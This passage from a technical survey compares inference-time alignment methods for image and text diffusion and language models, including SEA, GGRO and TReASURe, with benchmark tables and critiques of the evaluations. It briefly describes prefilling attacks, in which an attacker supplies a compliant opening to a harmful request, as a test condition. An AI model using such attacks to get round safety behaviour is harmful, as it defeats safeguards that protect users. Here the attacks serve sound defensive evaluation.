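| Best-of-N | – | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 |
| Direct noise optimisation, short | – | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 |
| Direct noise optimisation, long | – | about 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 |
| DDPO | 56 hours | 2 seconds | 7.18 | 0.287 |
| AlignProp | 12 hours | 2 seconds | 8.94 | 0.330 |

On the aesthetic score, the short version of noise optimisation matches DDPO, whose training takes as long as optimising about 1,130 images. The long version comes close to AlignProp, whose training takes as long as optimising about 145 images. Search therefore suits someone who wants a few images for each of many rewards, while fine-tuning suits a service that generates thousands of images for one reward. Fewer denoising steps would make search more competitive. With one minute per image, noise optimisation reached an aesthetic score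 of 6.77 using 20 steps, compared with 5.75 using 50. All these scores measure the reward being optimised, so they don't show which method over-optimises more.

For text, Faria and Smith gave QAlign and the DPO model equal computation at generation time. They did not count the computation used to train QAlign's reward model or the DPO model, though they estimated the latter at about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5 × 10¹² operations to write a 300-token answer, so 1,024 answers to a question need about 5 × 10¹⁵. QAlign writes about half as many tokens but also runs a reward model of the same size, so its total is similar. Training the DPO model therefore takes about as much computation as answering 3,600 questions with either method.

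A developer who expects far more questions than that can almost ignore the training cost. QAlign's 1.5-point lead is then a reason to choose it only if users are willing to pay for 1,024 samples per question, and most of that lead comes from TruthfulQA. On the other four tests, the two methods are within 0.3 points of each other on average.

Fine-tuning is also vulnerable to reward errors. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* reports that existing fine-tuning methods for diffusion models over-optimise significantly, producing unnatural and less varied images. Search can add to the gains from fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues searched over the starting noise of an SDXL model already fine-tuned with DPO, using about as much computation per prompt as generating 32 images. Fine-tuning had raised PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and search raised it to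 23.54. But PickScore was one of the verifiers used to select the images, and the test didn't include search on the original model, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning was still worth doing.

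## Diffusion methods applied to text, 2022 to 2026

Ideas also moved from image generation to text. The clearest case is classifier-free guidance, which researchers applied to ordinary language models within a year of its publication for images. Since 2025, diffusion language models have made further transfers easier.

### Classifier-free guidance for language models

To prepare an image model for classifier-free guidance, developers hide the prompt from some of the training examples. During generation, the program runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

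guided noise = noise without prompt + γ · (noise with prompt − noise without prompt)

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary generation. Larger values make images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* aimed to replace classifier guidance as a way to make this trade-off.

A language model needs no special training for this, because a program can simply delete the prompt from its input. In June 2023, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) took the formula from text-to-image generation and replaced the noise predictions with log-probabilities. For a prompt x, the text so far s and a possible next token z, it becomes

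log π(z | x, s) = log p(z | s) + γ · (log p(z | x, s) − log p(z | s)) + constant

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first has a probability of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. With γ = 1.5, its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.79 because the prompt makes it more likely.

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets, summed over a whole answer y, equals log p(x | y) plus a constant. The method therefore rewards answers from which one could guess the prompt, which is a measure of relevance but not of quality or safety.

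Sanchez and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 73.6% to 81.3%, above that of Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters. Human evaluators preferred the guided answers 75% of the time. Each token takes two passes through the network, which roughly doubles the computation. On five of nine tasks, guided models did not differ significantly from unguided models twice their size, so for those tasks guidance saves memory more than computation.

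DExperts had already steered text generation in 2021 by adding a multiple of the difference between an expert model's logits and an anti-expert's to a base model's logits. Classifier-free guidance, which came from diffusion research, uses the same arithmetic but subtracts the logits that the same model produces without its prompt, so it doesn't require training an expert and an anti-expert.

### Why gradients are harder to use on tokens

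Classifier guidance changes an image slightly in the direction that raises the reward. Text can't be changed slightly in this way because tokens are discrete, with no intermediate token between "cat" and "dog". A reward model's gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to its input, but replacing a token is a large change, so the prediction can be badly wrong. Plug and Play Language Models avoided this problem in 2019 by adjusting GPT-2's internal state instead of its tokens.

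Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, adjust the logits of a whole response. Their method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), works as follows:

1. The base model writes a response, and the program stores the logits at every position.
2. The program computes how the logits should change to raise log p(y | x) + r(x, y)/β, the logarithm of the tilted distribution up to a constant.
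3. It moves all the logits a small step in that direction and adds random noise.
4. After up to 50 such steps in the timed tests, it turns the logits back into text.

Steps 2 and 3 are Langevin dynamics, which would sample from the tilted distribution if the logits were the real output and the program took enough small steps. To get a gradient, the program uses the straight-through estimator, which feeds the most probable token at each position into the networks but computes the gradient as though it had fed in a blend of all tokens, weighted by probability.

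The procedure looks much like guided diffusion but was not necessarily borrowed from diffusion models. Yuan and colleagues place it in a line of energy-based text generation that includes COLD, a 2022 method by Qin and colleagues that also ran Langevin dynamics on text.

The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | One response | Best-of-64 | SEA |
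|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, base | 66.0 | 43.9 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, base | 50.8 | 28.3 | 6.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, base | 14.4 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

On the 8B model, SEA took 9.2 seconds per response, compared with 7.3 for best-of-64. A shorter version of SEA took 4.7 seconds and still produced fewer harmful responses than best-of-64. SEA needs more memory because it backpropagates through the networks.

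SEA also resists prefilling attacks, in which an attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer. A left-to-right model tends to keep complying after such an opening, and best-of-N only chooses among the model's continuations. SEA instead changes every position at once. In one example, it made "However" about 12 times as likely immediately after the attacker's opening.

Other results raise doubts about how much the reward gradient contributes. SEA normally runs from four starting responses. With only one, it reduced the 1B base model's harmful responses from 66% to 14%, but a version without the reward reduced them to 31%. About two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the reward. Yuan and colleagues attribute that part to the random movement, which explores more responses.

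The best-of-N baseline is also questionable. On the MATH problems, best-of-8 had a lower average reward than a single response (4.84 against 6.19). That should not happen if the eight candidates and the single response come from the same distribution, so the candidates were probably generated with less favourable settings.

### Guiding tokens at uncertain positions

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (June 2026) changes single tokens and leaves the rest of the writing to the base model. Its method, GGRO, intervenes where the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

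H = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

The usual threshold for safety and helpfulness was 1.5, about as uncertain as an even choice among four or five tokens. The program then does the following:

1. The base model writes until the entropy passes the threshold, which ends a segment.
2. The reward model scores the text, and its gradient gives an estimate of how much each possible replacement for the segment's first token would raise the reward.
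3. The program inserts the token with the highest estimate, and the base model rewrites the segment from there.
4. After up to eight versions, the program keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on to the next segment.

The gradient only has to suggest a promising token. The base model then makes the text fluent, and the reward model checks the result, so a bad suggestion does little harm. The reward model still has to score unfinished text, which it was not trained to do. The paper relies on earlier evidence that these scores are fairly consistent when a segment is complete in meaning, and segments that end where the next token is uncertain often are.

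The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The harmful requests came with a prefilled opening that agreed to help, and Gemini graded helpfulness out of 10.

| Measure | One response | Best-of-64 | SEA | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (%) | 54.0 | 34.3 | 42.2 | 26.2 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (%) | 6.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Helpfulness | 8.03 | 8.67 | 7.34 | 8.75 |
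| ARC-Challenge science questions (%) | 84.0 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 94.3 |
| MMLU-Pro questions (%) | 44.1 | 52.5 | 49.9 | 54.0 |

GGRO's clearest advantage is in resisting attacks, though it also refused more harmless requests than best-of-64. Its other gains are small. On a 3B model, it tied with best-of-64 on helpfulness and ARC-Challenge and scored only slightly higher on MMLU-Pro.

Attacks succeeded 38% of the time against a version that used no gradients and only chose among ordinary segments, compared with 26% against the full method. On the two question sets, the gradients added only one or two points. Picking tokens at random in proportion to their estimates, instead of always taking the highest, lowered ARC-Challenge accuracy from 95% to 89%. The paper attributes this to noisy gradients, which often suggested incoherent tokens.

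GGRO took 367 minutes to answer 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64. It was slower than best-of-64 on short conversational answers, taking 252 minutes compared with 201. GGRO's MMLU-Pro accuracy kept improving with more computation, while the accuracy of best-of-N peaked and then fell even as its reward continued to rise.

In the retest, SEA did worse than best-of-64 on nine of the ten measures across the two models, whereas its developers had found the opposite. The retest used instruction-tuned models, which produce good candidates for best-of-N to choose from, while SEA's largest gains had been on weak base models. The GGRO paper adds that changing logits directly often makes text incoherent.

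### Language models that fill in blanks

A masked diffusion language model generates text by denoising, with masked tokens as the noise. During training, the program replaces a random share of a text's tokens with masks, and the network learns to predict all the original tokens behind them. Generation starts with a sequence of only masks. At each step, the network gives a probability distribution for every masked position, and the program fills in some of those positions, until no masks remain.

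Unlike left-to-right models, masked diffusion language models provide a preview of the finished text during generation. In one pass, the network can fill every remaining mask from its current predictions, producing a complete draft that an ordinary reward model can score. This draft serves the same purpose as the predicted clean sample in an image diffusion model.

The draft is unreliable early on because the network predicts each position separately. If two masked positions should become either "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, drawing each word independently gives "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Rewards computed from drafts sampled this way therefore vary widely.

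Another difficulty with search is that branches from the same state often turn out identical, a problem that Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to solve in *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Fresh noise makes every branch different in an image model, but the branches in a masked model all draw from the same parallel predictions for the masked positions, so they get the same tokens where the network is confident. With small steps, many branches don't change at all. If a program fills in 128 tokens over 1,000 evenly spaced steps, a step reveals no token 88% of the time, so four branches from one state are all exact copies of it 60% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that most sets of branches contained only one or two distinct texts, however many branches the program drew.

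### Tree search over masked text

Yu and colleagues' method, TReASURe, makes the branches differ by design:

1. For each partial text it has kept, the program skips directly to the next moment at which a token would appear and runs the network once.
2. It picks a masked position at random and creates one branch for each of the most probable tokens there.
3. It completes each branch by putting the most probable token in every other mask, and scores the result with the reward model.
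4. It keeps the highest-scoring branches and repeats until no masks remain.

By the paper's formula, getting five changed branches from 128 masks would take about 42 network passes with ordinary small steps, while TReASURe needs one. Always using the most probable token also removes the randomness from the scores. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining error:

error ≤ L · Σ (1 − probability of the most probable token)

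The sum runs over the masked positions, and L is the most that changing one token can change the reward. With ten masks, each predicted with 90% confidence, the error is at most L. But the bound limits only the difference between the score and the average over drafts whose words are drawn independently, so it doesn't cover errors like "New Angeles".

The table compares the methods on a masked model by Sahoo and colleagues. Classifiers score the text for grammar, toxicity and sentiment. Toxicity is a target to test how well each method finds rare outputs. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under GPT-2, and lower is better.

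| Method | Network passes | Grammar | Toxicity | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1,000 | 25.6 | 0.9 | 12.4 | 80.6 |
| Best-of-2 | 2,000 | 43.2 | 0.7 | 22.1 | 70.6 |
| TReASURe, 2 texts kept | about 250 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 98.7 | 15.4 |
| Best-of-16 | 16,000 | 77.6 | 11.1 | 65.6 | 42.5 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 16 particles | 16,000 | 76.4 | 9.7 | 61.3 | 41.6 |
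| TReASURe, 16 texts kept | about 2,000 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.1 |

The gains are very large, but the comparison leaves out the reward model's computation on the grounds that all the methods share it. The amount they use differs greatly. With two texts kept and five branches from each, TReASURe scores nearly 1,300 drafts, while best-of-2 scores two texts. The reported scores are also the same rewards that the search maximised, and repetitive text can have a perplexity as low as 5. The Feynman–Kac steering baseline may also be weak, since with eight particles it scored only 4% on toxicity here, whereas Singhal and colleagues had reported 64.7% for a text diffusion model.

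Yu and colleagues also state a theorem that keeping more texts never lowers the final reward. This can't be true in general for this kind of search, because branches from an extra text can crowd out a path that would have led to a higher final reward. In their experiments, though, keeping more texts consistently helped.

### Learning where to send the particles

Feynman–Kac steering moves particles with the base model and applies the reward afterwards, so if good outputs are rare, most of the computation goes into particles that it then drops. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a twist function to guide the moves, as Zhao and colleagues had done for left-to-right models. The method covers both image and text diffusion models. They credit the twisting to statistics and the cautious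 trust-region updates to reinforcement learning.

The algorithm alternates between sampling and training:

1. It generates a set of particles with the current twist and computes each one's weight, which shows how much more the target distribution favours that path than the current sampler does.
2. It raises all the weights to a power τ between 0 and 1.
3. It trains the twist to make the paths with high weights more probable, and repeats.

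Raising each weight to the power τ prevents a single path with a very large weight from dominating the training. With weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, the third path would have 99% of the influence, but setting τ to 1/3 reduces this to 76%. The method chooses τ so that the reweighted distribution stays within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler, which is the "trust region" in the paper's title.

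For text, the twist is a small network that adds a correction to the base model's logits. With three rounds of 16 particles, the method reduced GPT-2 perplexity to 29.8, compared with 36.7 for Feynman–Kac steering with 48 particles and 44.1 for best-of-48. Its grammar score was 0.73, compared with 0.39 for Feynman–Kac steering, but that comparison is unfair because only the new method's reward included grammar. The new method also produced less varied text.

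For images, the researchers steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward. The last two columns show measures that none of the search methods optimised.

| Method | Images generated | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0.233 | 0.428 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| Trust-region twisted SMC | 2 rounds of 4 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

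The new method scored highest on ImageReward, but best-of-8 did better on both other measures, so the small gain in reward may be over-optimisation. Comparing the methods at an equal number of images also leaves out the computation for training the twist, which best-of-8 doesn't need.

### Rejecting steps with a learned threshold

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, use rejection sampling, which draws a possible next state from the base model and accepts it with probability

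exp((V(next state) − B) / β)

or else draws again. If B is the highest possible reward, this gives exact samples for the value function V, but it can be very slow. With β = 1, B = 5 and typical values of 1, it accepts fewer than 2% of its draws. The method instead learns a threshold for each current state. A threshold of 1.5 would raise the acceptance rate to 61%. The price is a small bias, because the program can't accept a state that exceeds the threshold with a probability above 1.

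The researchers tested this on LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which had to write three sentences beginning with A, B and C. Best-of-2 satisfied 89% of these conditions on average, compared with 77% for unsteered text. The learned thresholds reached 92% with 1.59 times the unsteered model's computation, and 89% with 1.21 times. Best-of-N needs at least twice the unsteered model's computation. These figures exclude the one-time computation for training the value function and the thresholds.
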